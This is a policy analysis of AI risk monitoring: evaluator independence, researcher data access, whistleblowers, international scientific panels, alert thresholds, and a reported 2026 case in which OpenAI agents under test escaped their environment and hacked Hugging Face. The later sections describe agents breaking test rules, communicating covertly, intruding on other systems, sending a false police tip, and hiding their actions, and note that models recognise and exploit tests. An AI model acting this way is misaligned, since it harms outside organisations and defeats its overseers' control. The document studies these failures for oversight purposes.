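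The AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators to specialists from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should have expertise in the field they are testing and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. Some of them may later want a good score under the system they helped to shape, though few other people know enough about evaluation to advise on it.

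If an evaluator gets €1.2 million of its €2 million annual income from one developer, a harsh report could cost it 60% of its income. An evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs their permission to see models and documents, and may soften a criticism to keep it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside companies, and depended on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreeing to take part.

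Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

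Gyges is right about the lack of authority. But METR disclosed the ties itself, and its reviews of Anthropic have been critical enough to embarrass a client. Evaluators would be safer if developers paid into a common fund and a regulator chose which evaluator examined which developer. A contract could also guarantee access for a fixed period and let the evaluator announce any refusal.

### Data from platforms

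Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to obtain internal data from very large platforms and search engines to investigate systemic risks in the EU. Researchers who study AI models have no such right. Applicants under Article 40 apply to a national regulator, and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

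In the Grok case, a researcher could use this right to ask X for the data needed to estimate how fast the number of sexual images grew.

Article 40 also requires platforms to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing this access. This right of access doesn't extend to a model that a hospital uses directly. A researcher who wants to know how often the discharge letters it writes are wrong has to rely on the goodwill of the hospital or the developer.

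### Warnings from inside

An employee may know that a company has given a regulator a false answer. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. A company that dismisses someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. People who go to the press are generally protected only if they tried an authority first or had reason to fear an imminent danger to the public.

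The Directive covers breaches of law, so it may not help an engineer worried about something dangerous but legal. California's SB 53 protects warnings about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. But it covers only staff whose job includes handling critical safety incidents, which would leave out a salesperson who keeps hearing complaints from hospitals.

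Contracts can also stop people from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former staff from the agreements.

A single insider may be mistaken or have a grudge, so a monitoring body should use a tip mainly to decide what to ask. If an engineer says that Model M changed on 4 March, the body can ask every developer for the dates of all changes that month. It shouldn't quote a detail that only four people at the company know, because that could identify the engineer.

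### Complaints and court cases

A complaint from noyb, a privacy group, drew wide attention to the false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his children. Such a complaint can establish that a failure happened, and a regulator may then investigate how often it happens.

Courts can go further, because a judge can order a company to hand over records. In *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates against older people. Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. In 2025 the judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain AI features. A monitoring body could start a dependency map from such a list, but would probably not get one by asking the company.

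*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, which might reveal internal records. But the claims in a lawsuit are one side's account until someone tests them. Cases can take years, and a settlement may keep the evidence secret. Fear of such lawsuits is also one reason companies share so little information.

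### A part in writing the rules

Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on the Code of Practice in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on three drafts before the final version came out in July 2025.

Civil society groups mainly wanted developers to take discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights more seriously. After the third draft, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained that assessing such risks had become voluntary. The final version of the Code requires developers to consider such risks, but leaves discrimination off the main list. Nobody can tell how much the groups contributed to the change, because politicians were also pressing for it and the Code does not record whose comments led to which edits.

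Critics think taking part can help the organisers more than the participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in April 2025 that developers had special workshops with the chairs while civil society had far less opportunity to speak. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process that year. In the critics' view, the Commission can cite 1,000 participants, including people whose advice it ignored, as a sign of broad support. Gyges similarly argues that METR's presence could make Anthropic look supervised when no one is supervising it.

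Groups that stayed can cite results. For example, the final Code mentions privacy and sexually abusive content, as the Center for Democracy and Technology had wanted. A group that leaves keeps its name off a text it dislikes but gives up the chance to improve the wording. METR can likewise cite the incident that came to light because Anthropic was gathering records for METR.

These are modest gains, and the critics have the stronger case on the Code's main list. A monitoring body can make influence easier to check by publishing every substantial comment with its response and printing dissents next to the final text. It can also pay small groups for their time, since a charity with two policy staff can't read three long drafts as closely as a company with twenty lawyers.

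## Setting up an international body that pools the evidence

Suppose a faulty update to Model M causes near misses at two hospitals in each of 20 countries. If each country's monitoring body investigates only after three organisations report the same fault, none will investigate, even though 40 hospitals have reported it. An international body that received all the reports could start investigating after the third. It would also save developers work, because 30 national bodies each writing to six developers would send 180 requests for much the same information.

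The founders of such a body have to decide what it covers, who sits on it and where its information comes from. They also have to decide how fast it works, who pays for it and how much governments can change its findings. Two existing bodies have answered these questions differently. Both review research but do not collect their own reports from hospitals or banks.

### Two bodies that review the research

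Britain announced the International AI Safety Report at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. The UN General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

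| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | A writing team of over 30; more than 100 experts contribute in all | 40 members from all UN regions, who serve for three years |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate an adviser, who gives technical feedback only | The General Assembly appoints the members, who may not take instructions from any government |
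| Scope | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military AI |
| Publications | Reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with two updates in between | A preliminary report in July 2026, then yearly reports and thematic briefs |
| Limits | Makes no specific policy recommendations | Reviews existing research and may not prescribe policy |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that pre-release safety tests had become less reliable because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it. They also reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

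The UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, is broader in scope. The panel reports that the three largest suppliers hold over 60 percent of the world market at several points in the AI supply chain, including cloud services and paid access to models. It also warns that AI agents could create new systemic risks when they interact, for example by colluding. A report focused on the most advanced models could easily miss some of the panel's examples. For instance, machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

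Both reports warn that safeguards are falling behind what AI can do, and that firm evidence may come too late to act on. Governments shouldn't count these warnings as two independent opinions, because Bengio leads one report and co-leads the other, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers sit on the UN panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report for part of the argument.

The two bodies also handle disagreement differently. The Safety Report's writers decide which reviewers' comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. Advisers could add a dissent to the 2024 interim version, and Ireland's adviser complained that its tone was "excessively negative". The UN panel describes its report as a broad consensus and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point, so readers can't tell whether one member or fifteen doubt a particular sentence.

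Research on AI and jobs shows why the way a report presents conflicting evidence matters. The UN panel treated the difference between American and Danish employment findings as evidence that AI's effect depends on institutions, although the findings cover different age groups. The panel was more justified in saying, later in the report, that current research doesn't allow a clear conclusion about jobs.

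### Mandate

Some researchers doubt that a single body could do all this work well. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) pointed out that including more countries makes a report slower to produce, and covering more topics makes it less coherent. They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one with governments over several years, while independent scientists at another organisation would report at least yearly on the most advanced systems. The two groups could share advisers and attend each other's meetings, but neither would have to wait for the other before publishing.

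The present arrangement is close to this proposal in scope. The 2026 Safety Report dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to complement the UN panel's work. But the UN also assigned the writing of its report to independent experts, so neither report has the government co-authorship that Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN.

This division roughly follows the dispute over the word "systemic". The Safety Report will be more useful to people who worry most about the most capable models, and the UN panel's report to those who worry about wide use. Some risks don't fit the division, because an army and a criminal gang might exploit the same flaw in a power station's software, but the UN panel can't assess military AI.

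In an earlier proposal, *The world needs a global AI observatory*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues saw "multiple unconnected efforts" as the greatest risk and wanted one global body. They have a good point about data, because nobody can add up figures from two groups that define an incident differently. But different groups of scientists can usefully interpret the same figures in different ways, so it makes sense to have one shared collection of data and more than one report based on it.

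### Membership

Companies know the most about their models but also have the most to lose from an unfavourable report. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a University of Oxford paper written before the UN had settled its panel's design, suggested that companies advise the panel but not sit on its main committee. That committee would have 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. Two advisory councils, one for industry and one for civil society, would each meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on drafts. Each council could also add a footnote to the final report if all its members agreed.

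The proposal relaxes this rule for the working groups, which would do the detailed research. Each group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three with ties to industry. These members could point out technical mistakes but would be too few to win a vote on their own.

Separate councils would keep a large company from dominating a meeting that a small charity also attends, but the charity could no longer question the company directly. If a developer told its council that no hospital uses an old version of Model M, a patients' group that knew of three that do might never hear the claim. The body could address this by publishing both councils' comments and holding one joint session on each draft.

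The Safety Report uses a looser arrangement, in which 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations reviewed the draft. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies, is on the civil society list, so a body with two councils would need a clear rule about which organisations belong in each.

### Access to information

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University, who led research for the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, describes four ways to divide the work of collecting and analysing data. The table is based on The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*.

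| Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN, for the whole world | The UN | The UN disaster agency's global risk assessment | Can miss local conditions |
| The UN, country by country | The UN | Monitoring of food shortages in vulnerable countries | Needs many staff and much coordination |
| Each country | Each country, then the UN combines the results | The World Health Organization's monitoring of epidemics | Quality varies, and reports come late |
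| The UN | Each country | The World Bank's climate data portal | Nobody has to produce an overall assessment |

Fournier-Tombs expected the UN panel to begin with the first method and add the second and third over time. An observatory, such as the one the OECD runs for AI policy, could do the country-by-country work for the panel.

The third method is probably the best for finding shared failures in hospitals, because a national health service can ask its hospitals which models they use and the UN can't. But the results are useful only if countries count the same things. Suppose one country reports 300 AI incidents and near misses, while another counts only injuries and reports 20. The second may look safer only because it left out near misses. The international body should therefore supply the form and have staff who can ask countries about their answers. It could use the second method for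 countries that have no monitoring body of their own.

Information from companies is harder to get. The UN panel noted that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and neither the panel nor the Safety Report's team can demand more. Pouget and colleagues suggest having a trusted intermediary, perhaps a government AI security institute, collect companies' data, combine it and remove sensitive details before scientists see it. For example, six developers could each tell the intermediary how many hospitals use their models, and the scientists would see only the total and the largest developer's share. Some companies that would refuse to publish their own figures might agree to this, but the intermediary would still depend on their cooperation unless a law required them to share the data.

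Mulgan and colleagues' observatory would also keep a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, measured by the number of people affected, the hours they spend with the system, and what is at stake. This could be the most useful part of their proposal for tracking systemic risk. Incident databases already exist, but a register would show, before anything goes wrong, which systems many people depend on.

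The three measures need separate thresholds. If two million people use a chatbot for ten minutes a day, that comes to about 333,000 hours. A triage tool that spends two minutes on each of 30,000 patients is used for only 1,000 hours, but its mistakes can kill patients. A register that ranked systems by hours alone would put the chatbot far above the triage tool.

### Working method and speed

External specialists check the Safety Report's early drafts. The country nominees, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then comment on a combined draft. The 2026 edition came out in February and used evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 all of it was at least a year old. At the doubling rates the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows three- to eightfold in a year.

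Some of the Safety Report's conclusions have therefore aged. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control with no clear way to regain it. That may still be true, but the judgement predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested got into outside organisations' computers.

Shorter publications can help between full reports. The Safety Report's team issued an update on capabilities on 15 October 2025 and another on safeguards and risk management on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025) pages. Under Morse and colleagues' proposal, each working group would publish a report and an update six months later, and the main committee would use these to write the yearly report.

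The UN panel produced its preliminary report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online. The report came out on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so delegations had little time to study it. The next yearly report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. A body that wants governments to use its findings should publish at least a month before they meet, even if it has to leave out the newest evidence.

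### Funding

The UN panel's secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its work without Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run the Safety Report's secretariat. Pouget and colleagues thought an assessment of this kind needed a permanent home and long-term funding.

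Suppose a body costs €6 million a year and four donors share the cost equally. If one withdraws after an unwelcome report, the body loses €1.5 million and might have to dismiss a quarter of its staff. With 30 equal donors, it would lose €200,000. The larger group would take longer to assemble, so a new body could start with a few donors and build up a reserve to cover a year's costs.

### Governments and the climate panel

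Most proposals for an international body on AI refer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Its scientists review published research in working groups, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. According to Pouget and colleagues, this gives the findings strong political support, and governments use them directly in their policies.

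Approval by so many governments also makes strong statements difficult. Suppose each government has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others. The chance that none of the 195 objects is 0.99¹⁹⁵, or 14 percent. In practice, delegates negotiate wording that everyone can accept, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic to reach a compromise.

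A body on AI could adopt much of the IPCC's approach by taking nominations from many countries, reviewing existing research and leaving policy to governments. It could also give words about probability a fixed meaning, as the IPCC does when it uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90 percent.

The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI, because a full cycle takes five to seven years. Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled only every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold in five years, and the report would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

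An AI body would also have trouble relying on the kinds of sources the IPCC uses. Governments run many of the weather stations and satellites that climate scientists rely on, and a scientist who doubts a temperature record can often check it against another. AI companies own the records of how people use their models, and nobody outside the companies can collect the same data independently. The IPCC also relies on peer-reviewed papers, while much important AI research is published without peer review. Pouget and colleagues add that AI is more closely tied to national rivalry than climate change is, which gives governments a reason to withhold some of what they know.

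The UN Scientific Panel is more like the UN's committee on atomic radiation than like the IPCC. Governments give the radiation committee data and comment on its drafts, but they don't approve its reports. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this arrangement would work for AI, because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids economic questions.

Morse and colleagues looked for a compromise between scientists' independence and governments' support. An elected council of 40 states would need a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, to approve the yearly report or change its text. Any state could add a dissenting footnote. A single government could therefore no longer block a finding, although 27 could still remove one. The original wording would partly survive because the working groups would publish their own drafts first.

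A body that monitors systemic risk would do better to let governments choose the questions, such as how many hospitals rely on one model, but not change the answers. Governments could add signed dissents at the end. This would produce less political commitment than the IPCC's method, but a hospital that needs to know about a fault can't wait for governments to agree on how to describe it.

### The calls for a stronger body in autumn 2026

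Three appeals in autumn 2026 went beyond scientific reports. On 21 September, Norway and Finland published a joint call with leaders from other countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

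According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed by the next day, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the country's G20 presidency.

The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). This time Britain, France and Japan signed, along with six other states and nine companies, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* gives a list from the Canadian prime minister's office, which has only six states but adds a tenth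 company and four civil society organisations. Neither list includes the United States, China, India, Google or Meta.

The declaration does less than the September call to support a new institution, since its signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". But it is more useful for pooling evidence, because they promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, a monitoring body could compare tests from several countries without negotiating for each one.

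In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. A year later, American AI companies made White House commitments that left them to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

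This objection applies much more to a body that sets rules than to one that gathers evidence. Yet the United States is not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, even though the report is not binding. Two Americans sit on the UN panel, but in a personal capacity. China and India signed neither of the autumn texts, but both nominated advisers to the Safety Report and have experts on the UN panel. A body limited to evidence may therefore get the cooperation of countries that would refuse to join one that sets rules.

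On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN's record suggests that this will be difficult. It took about two years to go from its first advisory body on AI to the resolution that created the Scientific Panel, which has no power over anyone, and almost another year to produce the panel's first report. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the deadline will fall to his successor.

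### A short specification

The body specified below would pool evidence and have no power to compel anyone. It could begin with one sector in five or six countries, without a UN resolution.

| Choice | Specification | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Risks to whole systems from any AI model, old or new, with no policy recommendations | Influence over which remedy governments choose |
| Membership | 20 experts with no current ties to AI companies or governments; separate industry and civil society councils whose comments are public | Some of the knowledge of people who build the models |
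| Information from countries | The same short form every month from each national body, with near misses included | Coverage of countries that have no such body, until someone collects the data for them |
| Information from companies | One yearly request, through an intermediary that combines the answers | Details of individual companies, and any answers that companies refuse to give |
| Working method | A stated level of confidence for each main finding, with the number of members who disagree and their reasons | A simple message, since opponents can quote the dissents |
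| Speed | New data every month, an update every six months and a full report every year, at least a month before governments meet | Time for review, so the body will have to publish more corrections |
| Funding | At least 15 governments, none paying more than 15 percent, and a reserve of one year's costs | A quick start, unless a few donors pay for the first two years |
| Governments | They choose the questions and can add signed dissents within 30 days, but can't change the text | The commitment that comes from approving every line |

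## Deciding when to raise an alarm

A body that has found signs of a systemic risk has to decide whether to warn people before it is sure. In medicine, for example, a false alarm wastes doctors' time and makes the next warning easier to ignore, but patients may get hurt while the body waits for proof.

### When a warning is worth its cost

A warning costs something whether or not the threat is real, because people have to stop and check. It does some good only if the threat is real. If C is the cost, L is the loss that the warning would avert, and p is the probability that the threat is real, the expected gain from warning is pL − C. The body should therefore warn when

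p > C ÷ L

L is only the harm that the warning would prevent. If a faulty update would cost hospitals €5 million, but they would find most of the errors themselves within days, a warning might prevent only €1 million of that loss.

People tend to overestimate how likely an alarm is to be right when real threats are rare. Suppose one case in 100 is a real threat, and an automatic check flags 90 percent of real threats and 5 percent of harmless cases. Out of 10,000 cases, it flags 90 of the 100 real threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases. The alarm is therefore right 90 times out of 585, or about 15 percent of the time, and acting on it is worthwhile only if the averted loss is more than 6.5 times the cost of acting.

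If only one case in 1,000 were a real threat, the same alarm would be right less than 2 percent of the time, and the averted loss would have to be more than 56 times the cost to justify acting on it. Nobody knows the true rate for most AI risks, so the body should try several rates and see whether its decision changes.

The answer also depends on what people would have to do in response to the warning. Suppose that asking doctors to double-check every chest-pain rating would cost €100,000 and avert €1 million of harm if the fault is real. That is worth doing if p, the probability that the fault is real, is above 10 percent, so a probability of 15 percent is enough. Switching the tool off everywhere would cost €400,000 and avert €2 million of harm if the fault is real, so it is worth doing only if p is above 20 percent.

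If a second check with the same accuracy also goes off, and its errors are independent of the first check's, the probability rises from 15 to 77 percent, and switching the tool off becomes worthwhile. Waiting for the second result makes sense if it takes an afternoon, but after three weeks much of the harm will already have happened.

Repeated false alarms can also make hospitals less likely to respond. In the example, the body would raise five or six false alarms for every real threat it caught. If each one led 5 percent of the remaining hospitals to stop responding, about a quarter would ignore the real warning. The averted loss would then have to be about 8.6 times the cost instead of 6.5. The body can limit this damage by telling hospitals how likely it thinks the threat is and reporting afterwards whether it was right.

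The formula is less useful for very large harms. If a disaster would cost €100 billion and a warning costs €1 million, the body should, under the formula, warn at any probability above 0.001 percent. Nobody can tell a probability of 0.001 percent from one of 0.0001 percent, so the body could end up warning about every disaster anyone can describe. It would do better to start with inexpensive steps, such as asking the developer a question, and save public warnings for threats backed by some specific evidence.

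### Alert levels

A body should have several levels of alert, since mild responses need less evidence than drastic ones. Participants in The Future Society's expert discussions in December 2025, part of the Athens Roundtable conference, thought that many organisations had never tested their response plans, and that confusion about who is in charge wastes time in a crisis. Ideas that gathered support included reporting duties that grow with the severity of an incident, and emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds and named leaders.

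The participants did not draw up a numbered scale. The one below applies their ideas to a fault in a hospital triage tool.

| Level | What triggers it | Whom the body tells | What it asks them to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | One credible report, or one indicator past its threshold | The hospital concerned and the tool's vendor | Keep the records and check recent cases |
| 2. Advisory | Three organisations report the same fault within 30 days, or a test confirms it | Also every hospital that uses the tool, the model's developer and monitoring bodies abroad | Have a doctor check the ratings that the fault could affect |
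| 3. Warning | The fault has harmed patients, or is likely to before the developer can fix it | Also the health regulator, the AI Office and ambulance services | Switch the tool off or go back to the earlier version |
| 4. Emergency | Emergency departments across a region can't treat patients safely | Also the health minister, the emergency services and the public | Move patients, call in extra staff and follow the national emergency plan |

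The body also needs rules on who can raise an alert. If a level 2 advisory needs the approval of a committee that meets on Tuesdays, a fault discovered on Friday evening will go unannounced for four days. One analyst on duty should be able to issue a level 2 advisory alone. A level 3 warning might need a second person's approval, with a named substitute if that person doesn't answer within an hour. Each alert should have an expiry date, because hospitals that are still checking for a fault the vendor has already fixed will take the next advisory less seriously.

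The Future Society also recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a risk threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply. This avoids waiting for a person to decide. But switching off a triage tool at a busy hospital could do more harm than the fault that triggered the circuit breaker, especially if staff have forgotten how to work without the tool. Circuit breakers suit a developer's test of AI agents much better, because stopping a test for a day harms hardly anyone outside the company.

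Participants disagreed about how early to act. Those who favoured precaution argued that some harms spread quickly and are irreversible, so companies should plan for plausible incidents before releasing a product. Others replied that such duties are burdensome and speculative, and that opponents will call them overreach. Both sides could accept the formula above and still disagree, because they expect different values of p and L. However, a warning that comes after irreversible harm can't avert it, which is a good argument for acting earlier in such cases.

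### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, a team noticed agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not know the agents had found a way to communicate with each other.

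Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were, and security staff see many alerts that turn out to be harmless. But pausing a test costs much less than a break-in at another company. If a pause costs €200,000 and could prevent €10 million of damage, it is worthwhile when the chance of preventing that damage is above 2 percent. Someone who knew of the observations in both May and June also had more reason to stop the test than someone who knew of only one, although the two probably weren't independent and so would not have raised the probability as sharply as in the earlier example.

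The table follows the case from Hugging Face's public report to the EU Scientific Panel's meeting, 85 days later.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous step | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in | – | Other companies learn of the attack, but not who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI's first disclosure | 5 | OpenAI's own models were responsible |
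| 26 August | OpenAI's fuller account, and an outside investigation | 36 | The missed signs, and an analysis of how the agents behaved |
| 21 September | The UN Scientific Panel's brief | 26 | What the case might mean for other companies and countries |
| 9 October | The EU Scientific Panel's special meeting | 18 | A basis for questions that the AI Office could put to the companies |

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company went public on 21 July. It called its first findings preliminary, and a week later it reported that the agents had also used four accounts on other services (OpenAI, 2026). Publishing an incomplete account was the right choice because it let other companies start searching their own records.

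But OpenAI did not mention the missed signs from May and June until 26 August. On the same day, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the decisions in May and June were outside their remit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had already noted that METR's review would answer specific questions rather than fully investigate the causes.

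In its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI interpreted the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and earlier research. The brief reached governments about eight months before the panel's next yearly report is due. The panel released an unedited version so that world leaders would have it when they met in New York that week. On its page for the brief, the panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but recommended none.

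The AI Office already knew about the breach when the EU Scientific Panel met and didn't need an alert, so the panel mainly contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November, panel members were still deciding what their first work on loss of control and cyber risk would cover, according to the European Commission.

A company that stores data with Hugging Face needs to know within hours, while a government writing rules on testing can wait a few weeks for a better explanation. The most damaging delay came before any of these steps, in the about eight weeks between the first signs in late May and OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in happened during that time.

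Outsiders might have noticed something even earlier. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found traces of AI agents on a public web security service going back to at least 6 March, more than four months before Hugging Face's report. They linked at least some of the activity on the service to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. They published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* on 23 September, after the Hugging Face breach had given people a reason to look. A monitoring body could search for such traces routinely, though before July an analyst might easily have taken them for ordinary automated traffic.

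### When the people affected learn months later

Hugging Face itself discovered the break-in and learned within days who was responsible. Others have waited much longer. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Cable and colleagues also found that agents had tried to hack the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June, in what may have been part of the same incident.

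In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated it as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Neither case came close to a systemic failure or called for a public emergency alert. Telling the affected organisation is a separate decision with a much lower threshold. If a phone call and a short report cost a developer €1,000 in staff time and could avert €100,000 of harm, the developer should make the call even if it sees only a 2 percent chance of damage. The police could have checked whether anyone had acted on the tip, and the Australian government could have looked for other intrusions.

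Legal risk may still keep a developer from disclosing an incident. A duty to notify victims would help with that, but not if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. The dates in a developer's answers to the model information request would show which problem it has. If a 70-day delay consists of 65 days before discovery and 5 after, the developer needs better monitoring, whereas if most of the delay came after discovery, it needs a stricter rule about telling people.

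Organisations also may not notice such incidents themselves. Hugging Face's security team was looking for intruders, but a police officer who reads a false tip can't easily tell that an AI model wrote it.

### Was the Hugging Face breach systemic?

The known harm was local, and no whole system stopped working or suffered lasting damage. Hugging Face reported that the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. According to Scientific American, the company found no evidence of changes to its public models or software supply chain but was still checking whether partners' or customers' data had been affected. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products.

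The breach could have caused wider harm than it did. Many companies build products from models that they download from Hugging Face. If the agents had altered a popular model, the fault could have reached everyone who downloaded it before someone noticed. For example, if 2,000 companies downloaded the model each day and Hugging Face took five days to discover the change, up to 10,000 companies would have received the fault, and many would have passed it on to their customers. Under the definitions used for incident reports, the breach was an incident for Hugging Face and a hazard for the wider software supply chain.

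Some evidence also points to a shared failure. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, as Axios reported. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* counts these disclosures among the responses to the breach, along with questions from the US Congress and an industry pledge. One company's disclosure can prompt others to search their own records, which is a benefit of raising an alarm that is easy to leave out of L.

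The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took the breach as a sign of a larger problem. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel warned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. Bengio, its co-chair, explained that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had come together in a real system. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is.

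One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, went further and called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this emphasis. They argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. Calling this a model's misbehaviour, they argue, shifts blame away from the people who built and ran it. They also object to treating what agents write as evidence of human-like motives, since a model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and the situation.

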